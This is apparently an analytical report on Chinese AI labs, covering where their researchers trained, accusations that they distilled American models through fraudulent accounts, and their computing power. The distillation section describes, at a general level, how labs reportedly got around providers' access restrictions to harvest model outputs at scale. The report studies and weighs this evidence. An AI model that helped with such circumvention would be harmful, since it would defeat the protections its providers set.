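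The figures for the core group are unstable too. In the 2025 study, 14 core members had worked or studied only in China, and a year later the number was ten. The drop is more likely to come from corrections or new errors in the catalogue than from four members going abroad in the meantime.

When the catalogue merges two people, it adds one person's institutions and publications to the other's. Such errors tend to make authors look more international and more experienced than they are, so the true share who never left China is probably above 54 percent. Tech Buzz China describes DeepSeek's core researchers as entirely educated in China, but this description covers only where people studied. In the Hoover studies, even a brief research stay abroad counts as a foreign affiliation. Both sources support the claim that DeepSeek relies mainly on people trained in China.

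DeepSeek may be an extreme case. Across the labs that Tech Buzz China follows, about 63 percent of the researchers have a Chinese school on record, and some of them also studied abroad. Their most common foreign employer is Microsoft Research Asia, which is in Beijing. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University.

### Whether the authors were beginners

Zegart and Johnston dispute the idea that DeepSeek's researchers were inexperienced, calling them "not so green after all". The median DeepSeek author had 24 publications and 249 citations. The median author on OpenAI's o1 report had 16 publications and 338 citations, though a few famous researchers gave OpenAI a much higher average.

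Citations are a poor measure of experience in a field that moves this fast. One popular paper can bring a student hundreds of citations within a year, and everyone listed on a DeepSeek paper is credited with its citations. The update acknowledges that the jump to a median of 681 citations partly reflects attention to DeepSeek's 2025 work. Mixing up people with similar names may also have inflated the number of publications. Neither study gives the authors' ages or graduation dates, so they can't refute Liang's statement that most of his staff were recent graduates or still students.

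The papers give some idea of how DeepSeek divided the work. The company named 18 of R1's 194 contributors as core contributors. Four of the 18 had been the only core contributors to an earlier coding model, and those four had worked on all five papers. A small, stable group therefore had the leading roles, and by early 2025 its members had worked at the company for at least a year, however young they were.

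DeepSeek's lists are also unusually broad. The V2 paper lists 156 contributors, including 31 who worked only on data annotation, and the V3 paper lists 197, including 30 who did. Liang later said that half of his core researchers were labelling data, which suggests that this work had grown a great deal, unless he was counting differently. Both papers have a category for business and compliance staff but none for safety, though some of the engineers may have worked on safety.

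People listed as authors may no longer work at DeepSeek. At least three of the 31 people credited on all seven papers had left for competitors.

### Who returns from the United States

According to the Hoover update, 70.3 percent of the DeepSeek authors who had worked or studied in more than one country ended up in China. Johnston and Zegart treat this as evidence that the United States trains researchers and then fails to keep them. Their sample can't support that conclusion because it includes only people who worked for a Chinese company and excludes those who stayed in America and joined Google or OpenAI.

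*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) measures how many researchers leave the country by tracking 100 who were at American institutions in 2019. All had taken their first degrees in China and had published in 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

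A few returns can still matter a lot. Yang was one of the ten, and two others took leading positions at large technology companies. In Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*, the China specialist Lizzi Lee argues that returning researchers bring knowledge that papers don't contain, such as a sense of which questions are worth pursuing. More of the 100 may leave later, since Tech Buzz China finds that Chinese researchers who return from abroad typically do so after seven to ten years.

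Stanford HAI reports in its 2026 AI Index that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year. Its chart shows arrivals minus departures, which averaged about 26 people a month in 2025, down from a peak of 325 in 2022, so the fall could be partly due to more people leaving. The data come from a company that tracks AI talent outside China, so they don't measure how many Chinese researchers stay home.

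Among authors at the 2019 NeurIPS conference who took their first degrees in China, 37 percent were at Chinese institutions and 56 percent at American ones, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. By 2025, nearly 70 percent were staying in China, according to figures from The Economist in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Half of that year's researchers had begun their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019. Some of this change could come from American companies publishing less of their work, which would raise China's share without anyone moving. But the increase is large and fits Tech Buzz China's finding that the number of people completing AI doctorates in China has grown almost eightfold since 2015. Chinese labs can therefore recruit a growing share of their researchers at home, even if most of those already in America never return.

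## Evidence on training with American models' answers

American companies and officials say Chinese labs take a shortcut by training their models on answers from Claude, GPT and other American models, a practice called distillation. If distillation explains much of their progress, the labs could fall further behind once American companies protect their models better.

### How distillation works

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to each possible next word. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that customers of a closed model can't do this because they don't see those probabilities. People now use the term for a simpler method, which trains a model using only the text that a stronger one writes.

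A lab first collects questions or tasks. It sends them to a stronger model, called the teacher, and records the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. It then removes bad answers, for instance by checking calculations or running code. Finally, it trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers piece by piece, which is called supervised fine-tuning.

The teacher can also grade the student's attempts at a task. It scores each attempt against a list of criteria, and the training software rewards the student for high scores. The student then learns from its own attempts, and the teacher provides only the scores.

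### Permitted and forbidden uses

Much distillation is uncontroversial, and labs openly learn from one another's open-weight models. Thinking Machines, an American lab, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

The maker of a closed model usually forbids customers to use its answers to build a competing model. Lambert writes in Interconnects that American academics and open-model developers used to worry about these terms, but that this faded in 2024 and no provider had acted against the smaller developers. Chinese labs are therefore not the only ones to break such terms. Using false identities or stolen payment details, which Anthropic also alleges, is more serious than breaking a contract.

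Some American commentators oppose the restrictions on distillation. The technology analyst Ben Thompson proposed a law that would stop providers from forbidding distillation, at least by American companies, and make it clearly legal to collect training data. Willison (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, found the idea interesting partly because the labs that forbid distillation had themselves trained on unlicensed data.

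### What Anthropic has reported

OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of copying its models' reasoning when R1 came out. In February 2026, it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, Lawfare notes. Anthropic gave much more detail that month. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three labs:

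| Lab | Exchanges | Skills targeted | Basis for naming the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically acceptable answers | Account data traced to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agent work, coding, data analysis, vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | Request data, infrastructure and product timing |

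Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic then accused Alibaba of a much larger campaign. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, it reported 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reports over 151 million for May to July. The periods overlap, so the counts can't be added.

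Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's recorded reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But Qwen 3.5 first came out in February, so exchanges from May or later can't have shaped that release. Either Alibaba had collected other data earlier, or the claim refers to later versions in the series. Anthropic also says Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments and study new model designs. That would speed up Alibaba's research even if no Qwen model trained on Claude's answers.

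In the September report, Anthropic also says that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed their own users' conversations into Claude and trained on its responses. Some of the conversations contained names, email addresses and company data.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 22 July, six days after Kimi K3 came out, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that "we have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop the model, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi"偷师"Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that he also said Moonshot had built an internal platform to distil American models on a large scale. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that researchers criticised the lack of evidence. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said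 it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, answered with a joke about a world record. He said Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to distill, train and release a frontier model in 15 days, Wallstreetcn reports. Fable 5 had in fact been public for 37 days when K3 came out.

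That is still too little time to build a model of K3's size from scratch, but it may be enough to add Fable's answers late in post-training. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model suggests that a lab with a working system can start collecting a new model's answers almost at once. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks the timing means that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable, clearly contributed to K3 but was "nothing close to the whole story".

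Anthropic's September report mentions one distillation case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model. The company had seen no attempts to distill Mythos itself, so the model was presumably Fable. This makes it more credible that a Chinese lab had collected Fable's answers by August. Even if the lab was Moonshot, answers collected after K3's training ended can't have improved K3.

### The accusation by US agencies

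On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). They accused Z.ai, which was not among the three labs Anthropic named in February, of extracting billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

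The agencies wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing directed them. They also argued that DeepSeek's training cost figure of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies answered the outlet's requests for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

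China's Commerce Ministry had already answered the accusations over K3. In CSET's translation of *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the spokesperson says the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and amount to a double standard, because many American companies have distilled Chinese models. Thinking Machines' use of Kimi supports the claim about American companies. But the two cases are not equivalent, because Moonshot had published that model's weights for others to use, while Anthropic forbids what it accuses the Chinese labs of doing.

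### What outsiders can check

Anthropic has published counts, the skills each lab targeted, the kinds of data it used to identify the labs, and an approximation of a typical prompt. It has not published the account records that would let outsiders check who sent the requests. The White House statement on K3, as the press reported it, was less detailed, mentioning a distillation platform at Moonshot but not how officials knew about it.

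Records of requests also can't show what a lab did with the answers. Almost all the researchers visitors met in the spring used Claude to write code, so some traffic from Chinese labs must be ordinary programming. Anthropic says the campaigns looked different from normal use because the prompts were highly repetitive and focused on a few valuable skills. That makes training a likely purpose.

Some evidence doesn't depend on American companies. Zhang Chi, who had worked at ByteDance, said many Chinese companies distilled American models to avoid paying experts for data. Some Chinese models also identify themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training directly on Claude's text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how researchers compared models' favourite words and phrases, with results that suggest DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's answers to training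 on Gemini's. Epoch's author is unsure how much to conclude from this, partly because others have suggested that Anthropic's models were trained on DeepSeek's output. A model can also pick up such phrases from AI-written text on the internet.

This evidence makes it very likely that several Chinese labs trained on American models' answers, but how this training affected their models is much less certain.

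### How much text the labs could have collected

Comparing Anthropic's counts with the size of training datasets requires an assumption about how many tokens each exchange contained. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. DeepSeek reported pre-training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 15 trillion. For post-training, Lambert's comparison is Olmo 3, an open American model whose supervised fine-tuning used about 20 billion tokens. With these figures, Anthropic's February counts give:

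| Lab | Tokens collected | Share of 15 trillion pre-training tokens | Compared with 20 billion post-training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.5 to 3.75 billion | 0.01 to 0.03% | 0.08 to 0.19 times |
| Moonshot | 34 to 85 billion | 0.2 to 0.6% | 1.7 to 4.3 times |
| MiniMax | 130 to 325 billion | 0.9 to 2.2% | 6.5 to 16 times |
| All three | 166 to 414 billion | 1.1 to 2.8% | 8 to 21 times |

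The amounts are tiny next to a pre-training dataset. Compared with a post-training dataset, they are large for Moonshot and MiniMax and small for DeepSeek. The separate rows are more informative than the total, because each lab trains its own models.

The assumed length of an exchange may be too high. An agent sends a new request at every step and often repeats the earlier ones, so most of the text in many exchanges may be duplicated. The US agencies described "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which, taken literally, suggests about a thousand tokens per exchange. At that length, Moonshot would have collected 3.4 billion tokens and MiniMax 13 billion, before discarding poor answers.

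Even those amounts could be useful. DeepSeek passed much of R1's reasoning ability on to smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or four billion tokens in all, according to Epoch AI's calculation.

Under Lambert's assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 10 to 25 percent of the pre-training dataset. No lab needs that much text for fine-tuning, so most of the exchanges were probably much shorter or highly repetitive. At a thousand tokens each, they would still total 151 billion tokens, more than seven times Olmo 3's dataset.

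### Why a small amount can matter

Relatively few good examples can teach a pre-trained model to use the knowledge it already has, for instance by splitting a problem into steps and checking each result.

Such examples also help reinforcement learning get started, because a model that never succeeds at a task never gets a reward. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts. In 1,600 attempts, it will average 0.16 successes, so it will probably learn nothing. If examples from a stronger model raise its success rate to 5 percent, the same 1,600 attempts will produce about 80 successes to learn from.

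Distillation is also cheap. Moonshot's 34 to 85 billion tokens would cost $1.7 million to $4.3 million at $50 per million tokens, the price of Claude Fable 5's output. American labs reportedly pay more than that for some individual training environments.

### How much distillation explains

Epoch AI estimates that distillation can give a lab the benefit of several times more computing power, but probably not ten times more. The estimate is based on scattered cases, and its author calls it a weak guess. Olmo 3, for example, beat similar open models with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its method. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If distillation tripled the value of a lab's computing power, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to a little over threefold. That would help the lab a great deal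 but still leave it well behind.

Lambert thinks distillation matters less than its critics claim, mainly because of how labs now train their best models. Supervised fine-tuning is only the start of a long process, and reinforcement learning accounts for a growing part of a model's ability. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained has to generate its own attempts at tasks, so a lab can't use Claude's answers instead. Generating these attempts takes most of the computing power used at this stage.

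Copying is also difficult, because a teacher model's answers sometimes make the student model worse, and the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Lambert calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for V4, and in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* he writes that distillation contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". But he also says that the amount of text Moonshot and MiniMax may have collected could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

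Beren (2026) supports him in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* with an example from DeepSeek's R1 paper. DeepSeek trained one version of its reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of reasoning. This worked, though it was less efficient and the model behaved oddly in some ways. Beren works at Zyphra, a lab that also distills other models, so he has some interest in defending the practice. The example shows that labs can train a reasoning model without a teacher model's reasoning, but it doesn't show how much longer that would take.

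Thompson, by contrast, argued that labs also use distillation during reinforcement learning and that it was becoming more important. Anthropic's account of DeepSeek using Claude as a grader fits his description. Lambert replied that such grading doesn't improve a model much and that using Fable for it at scale would be too expensive. Lambert also inferred from DeepSeek's numbers that it had probably run only a small experiment.

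Anthropic disagrees with Lambert about the overall effect. In February, it wrote that the Chinese labs' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". In September, it added, without giving a figure, that its own research had found significant improvements from fewer exchanges than the labs had collected. Anthropic competes with these labs and has used their distillation as an argument for export controls, so independent measurements would be valuable. The best test would be to train the same model twice, once with the American answers and once without, and compare the results, but nobody outside the Chinese labs can do this for their best models.

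The labs made millions of requests at the risk of losing access, which suggests that they found the answers useful. But a teacher model's answers can't replace pre-training or the reinforcement learning that follows, so the agencies go beyond the published evidence when they describe distillation as "the core" of the labs' strategy.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models would set Chinese labs back temporarily and hurt independent start-ups most, since large technology companies have more data of their own. Beren thinks the labs distill mainly because it is cheaper and easier than hiring experts, of whom China has plenty. Liang's remarks to investors about the cost of good labelling suggest that replacing the data would still take some effort.

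### Whether distillation leaves uneven skills

Lambert calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged". A lab can improve quickly in an area where it has no training system of its own, while gaining little elsewhere. DeepSeek's distilled models, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, show how uneven the results can be. Epoch gives these scores, in percent, on two sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions:

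| Model | AIME (harder mathematics) | MATH | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student with 7 billion parameters | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter student scored only 4.5 points below R1 on MATH but more than 22 points below it on each of the other two tests. Anyone who looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate how much of R1's ability the student had acquired. Some of the difference comes from the students' small size, so a model as large as K3 might not have the same weaknesses.

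K3's results partly fit this pattern. K3 came close to the leading American models in coding and agent work, which Moonshot had allegedly targeted in its requests to Claude, but did worse in hard mathematics and hacking. However, Moonshot could have produced the same pattern without distillation by concentrating its own reinforcement learning on coding.

Anthropic says general reasoning learned from a stronger model can also improve skills that hardly appear in the collected text, including dangerous ones in biology and hacking. Kratsios wrote in April that distilled models don't reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Both may be right, since a distilled model can improve in many areas and still fall short of the original in most of them.

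### Whether a copier can overtake its source

A student model trained on all of a teacher model's answers also learns the teacher's mistakes, but a lab can filter out many of them if it can recognise correct answers. Suppose the teacher has a 40 percent chance of solving each problem in a hard set on any one attempt, and the lab records four independent attempts at each problem. At least one attempt will be correct for about 87 percent of the problems (1 − 0.6⁴), so the lab can train the student on only correct solutions to those problems. The student may then do better on a single attempt than the teacher did, and reinforcement learning can improve it further.

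Lambert gives an example of a model that surpassed the one it learned from. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, and he attributes much of this to distillation from Opus inside the company. He considers it unlikely but not impossible that a Chinese lab will overtake the American frontier this way.

Timing is the harder problem for a follower, because it can collect answers only after the American company has released a model, and must then train its own. Epoch AI therefore considers distillation mainly a way to catch up, and thinks a lab needs better methods or data of its own to take the lead. Catching up this way can still make it easier to take the lead later, because a lab that saves computing power on known skills can use more of it for new ideas.

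American labs also distill, and Lambert says they keep some models unreleased for this purpose. A new American model may therefore have learned from a stronger teacher than any available to Chinese labs. If more companies restrict their best models as Anthropic has restricted Mythos, Chinese labs will have to learn from weaker teachers or rely more on their own reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of computing power.

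## Computing power: measured shortages and delayed releases

Labs that lose access to American models' answers need more computing power to compensate, and Chinese labs have far less of it than their American competitors. Chinese lab leaders have said so for years, but they had their own reasons to say it. By 2026, outsiders were counting the labs' chips using customs records, power figures and court documents. In November, a new US rule threatened the labs' access to chips abroad, which provided a first rough test of how much the shortage slows them down.

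### How outsiders count chips

Most estimates are in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. To convert another chip, analysts divide its peak number of eight-bit operations per second by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is worth about half an H100 by this measure, according to Epoch AI. The unit ignores memory, software and the connections between chips. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so the measure probably overstates how much useful work Huawei's chips do.

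Electricity is the most useful clue to how much computing power American labs have. OpenAI disclosed that it had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips but don't say how many their AI labs use, so estimates for those labs are less certain.

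Chips in China are harder to count because many arrived illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number smuggled in two ways. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say disappeared from legitimate supply chains. Epoch lowers that figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scales it up because it assumes that only about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, which gives 530,000. Two cases, involving staff of the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total, so this estimate depends heavily on whether those allegations are true. The second method multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each one handles, then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass those sellers, which gives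 700,000. Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

| End of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |
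| All of China, without smuggled chips | about 1.2 million | – |
| All of China, with smuggled chips | about 1.9 million | 1.5 to 2.8 million |

The figures for China follow from Epoch's statement that the 300,000 missing chips equal roughly a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. The range in the last row reflects only the uncertainty about smuggling.

### Whether OpenAI has as much as all of China

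Understanding AI cited an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. Epoch's figures for the end of 2025 support this, with OpenAI at 1.74 million H100-equivalents and China at about 1.9 million. The uncertainty ranges overlap so much that either could have had more. Excluding smuggled chips, OpenAI had nearly one and a half times as much compute as China.

The two figures are not fully comparable. OpenAI's figure covers one company's AI work, while the Chinese total counts every owner's leading AI chips in the country, whatever their use. That makes the Chinese labs look better supplied than they were. But the total also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese labs trained their best models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100's, which they accessed through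 partners abroad. The estimate is therefore a better guide to the chips inside China than to the chips its labs could use.

Estimates of national shares also depend on the method. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports from customs records that 72 percent of the AI compute built since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, or seven to one. An older Epoch AI count of large chip clusters gave 75 and 15 percent in May 2025, or five to one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counted chips by owner rather than location. It found that five American companies owned over 70 percent and all Chinese companies together just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips, or about fourteen to one. The Chinese share had been falling.

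No comparable set of estimates exists for individual Chinese labs. The most specific figure is for DeepSeek and comes from leaked, unconfirmed minutes of Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors. The Yicai journalist Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that, according to the minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. If each chip is roughly equivalent to an H100, DeepSeek had about 1 percent of China's total compute in the spring of 2026, and OpenAI had 87 times as much as DeepSeek several months earlier. OpenAI had passed 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2023, so DeepSeek was more than two years behind it in compute.

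ByteDance and Alibaba must have far more computing power than DeepSeek, given what they spend. A country's total computing power is a poor measure of what any one lab can do, because a lab can't train models on its competitors' chips.

### What a lab does with too few chips

According to Interconnected, some labs told the spring visitors that they used three chips for research experiments for every one in pre-training and one in post-training. They reasoned that a failed large run wastes months of scarce computing time, so it is better to try many ideas on small models first and scale up only what works.

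Suppose a lab has 20,000 H100-equivalents and follows the 3:1:1 rule, which leaves 4,000 for pre-training. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, and a large training run might keep it busy 30 percent of the time. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that pre-training Moonshot's Kimi K3 took roughly 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. A run of that size would take the 4,000 chips about 116 days, so the lab could attempt three a year at most. Using all 20,000 chips would still take 23 days and would halt the lab's other work. A fifth of OpenAI's fleet could in principle finish the same run in little more than a day.

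Epoch AI estimated in earlier work that OpenAI also spent most of its 2024 research and training compute on experiments rather than final runs, so the ratio isn't peculiar to China. A 3:1:1 split can't describe all the chips of a lab with customers, because it leaves none for serving them, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Chinese labs differ in how little compute they have to divide. When the visitors told one group of researchers roughly how many chips OpenAI has per researcher, Xu writes, "their jaws literally dropped".

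### Nvidia for training, Huawei for answering users

Chinese labs also have to decide which chips to use for training models and which to use for answering users. During training, thousands of chips do heavy calculation and constantly exchange results, so one slow or faulty machine can hold up the rest. When a model answers users, it generates text piece by piece, and its speed often depends more on how fast the chip reads the model from memory than on how fast it calculates. Huawei's chips are much closer to Nvidia's in memory than in calculation.

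Cunningham compares Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's GB300. The Nvidia chip has about twice the memory and produces about three times as much text when answering users, but does eight to ten times as much useful work in training. These figures come from Cunningham's own engineering model, and independent measurements are scarce. The figures are consistent with DeepSeek's experience. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that DeepSeek struggled to train a model on Huawei's chips in 2025, even with Huawei's engineers on site, though the engineers had more success getting the chips to run one. According to the leaked minutes, Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s by 2026. Cunningham calculates that this is plausibly enough to serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of its post-training, but finds no proof that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei hardware.

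According to ChinaTalk, Liang told the investors that larger internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He bought from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry. If the minutes are accurate, the comment about noncompliant chips was unusually frank for the head of a Chinese lab discussing export controls.

Meituan is the main exception to this division of work. Its LongCat 2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, and the company says it trained the model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips without having to return to an earlier saved version. Cunningham finds the account technically consistent. Meituan said that each chip had less than 80 gigabytes of memory, which suggests an older Huawei chip or something similar, and a large cluster of those could have finished in about a month. Meituan hasn't disclosed how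 long the run took or how often machines failed. LongCat also scores well below the best models, so it shows that Chinese chips can complete a large training run, but not that they can produce a frontier model.

Moving between Nvidia and Huawei chips takes engineering time, which the chip counts don't include. DeepSeek trains its models in an eight-bit number format that Huawei's older Ascend 910C can't process directly, so its engineers convert models to another format to run them on that chip. DeepSeek has also written its own programming language to make its software less dependent on Nvidia's. According to the minutes, the resulting loss of performance is only 1 to 2 percent, but an American lab with enough Nvidia chips could have assigned the engineers who did this work to its next model.

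### Doing more with each chip

Two techniques account for much of the Chinese labs' reputation for efficiency. One is mixture of experts, the design in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. A common rule of thumb for the work of pre-training is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

LongCat activates about 48 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 35 trillion tokens, which works out to 1.0 × 10²⁵ training operations. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters for every token would have required 33 times as many. Moonshot hasn't said how much text K3 was trained on, so Cunningham's estimate assumes the same 35 trillion tokens. On that assumption, K3's design cuts the computation by a factor of 27.

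These factors overstate the real saving. A model that used all its parameters all the time would probably learn more from the same text, so a lab could match K3 with a conventional model much smaller than 2.8 trillion parameters. American labs use the technique too, so while it can explain how Moonshot had enough computing power to train K3, it can't by itself explain how Moonshot made up for having fewer chips.

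The other technique reduces the computation needed for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the earlier ones. In standard attention, this computation grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 100,000 tokens requires about five billion comparisons. If the model first picks out the 2,000 most relevant earlier tokens and compares only those, it needs at most 200 million, or 25 times fewer, plus the computation needed to pick them. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs had found methods that cut these calculations "by an order of magnitude". He was describing only attention, which is a small part of the total computation for short texts. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, by contrast, mainly saves memory.

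Reducing the compute that attention requires matters most for agents, which reread long histories at every step, so it also reduces the compute needed to train them with reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American labs can adopt them and use them on many more chips.

### How long a lag the shortage predicts

A simple calculation gives the lag one would expect if compute were all that mattered. Suppose a Chinese lab has a tenth of an American lab's compute, and staying at the frontier takes four times as much each year, which is how fast OpenAI's compute grew in 2024 and 2025. If the Chinese lab's compute grows at the same rate, it will reach today's American level after t years, where

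4ᵗ = 10, so t = log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.7 years

That is a lag of 20 months, though the figure depends on both assumptions. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown by only about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Slower growth makes the lag longer because the follower takes more time to reach any given level.

| Chinese lab's share of American compute | Lag if compute grows 4× a year | Lag if compute grows 2.5× a year |
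|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 14 months | 21 months |
| One tenth | 20 months | 30 months |
| One twentieth | 26 months | 39 months |

Most estimates of the actual lag in 2026 were between four and eight months. If compute grows fourfold a year, a lab with half the American compute should be six months behind. A lab that is six months behind with a tenth of the compute has therefore made up a factor of five in some other way.

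According to the DeepSeek minutes, the company believed it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power. The formula predicts a lag of 26 months for that gap in computing power, which leaves a factor of 2.5 to 5 in computing power unexplained. DeepSeek's estimate of its lag is longer than the eight months that CAISI measured for V4. Liang may have had unreleased American models in mind, or he may have wanted to show investors how much the company needed their money.

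Part of the answer is that the formula assumes a given capability always takes the same amount of compute, when that amount falls as methods improve. If it also halved every year, the follower's effective compute would grow eightfold a year rather than fourfold, and the 20-month lag would shrink to 13. Chinese labs benefit from such improvements whether they make them or read about them. A follower can also avoid repeating many of the leader's failed experiments. Distillation alone could supply much of the missing factor, if Epoch AI is right in its low-confidence guess that it multiplies a lab's effective compute several times. The AI policy researcher Lennart Heim said in *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) that he would expect a bigger gap without distillation.

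Each of these explanations could account for a large part of a factor of five, so they can't all be as strong as their advocates think. Claims about working culture may be overstated too. A lab that cooperates well surely wastes less, but more efficient methods and distillation could explain the numbers without a large effect from culture.

According to the minutes, Liang attributed every difference in talent, models and applications to computing power. But by the calculation, compute alone would have put DeepSeek further behind than he said it was.

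### The rule of 19 November and the late models

A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences when data centres outside China provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. Renting abroad had let Chinese companies use Nvidia's best chips without importing them, so the rule threatened their access to the hardware that Graylin had described as the basis of frontier training.

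A week later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation. Z.ai had still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the source said the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. According to the article, Moonshot expected the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it lost its overseas computing power entirely.

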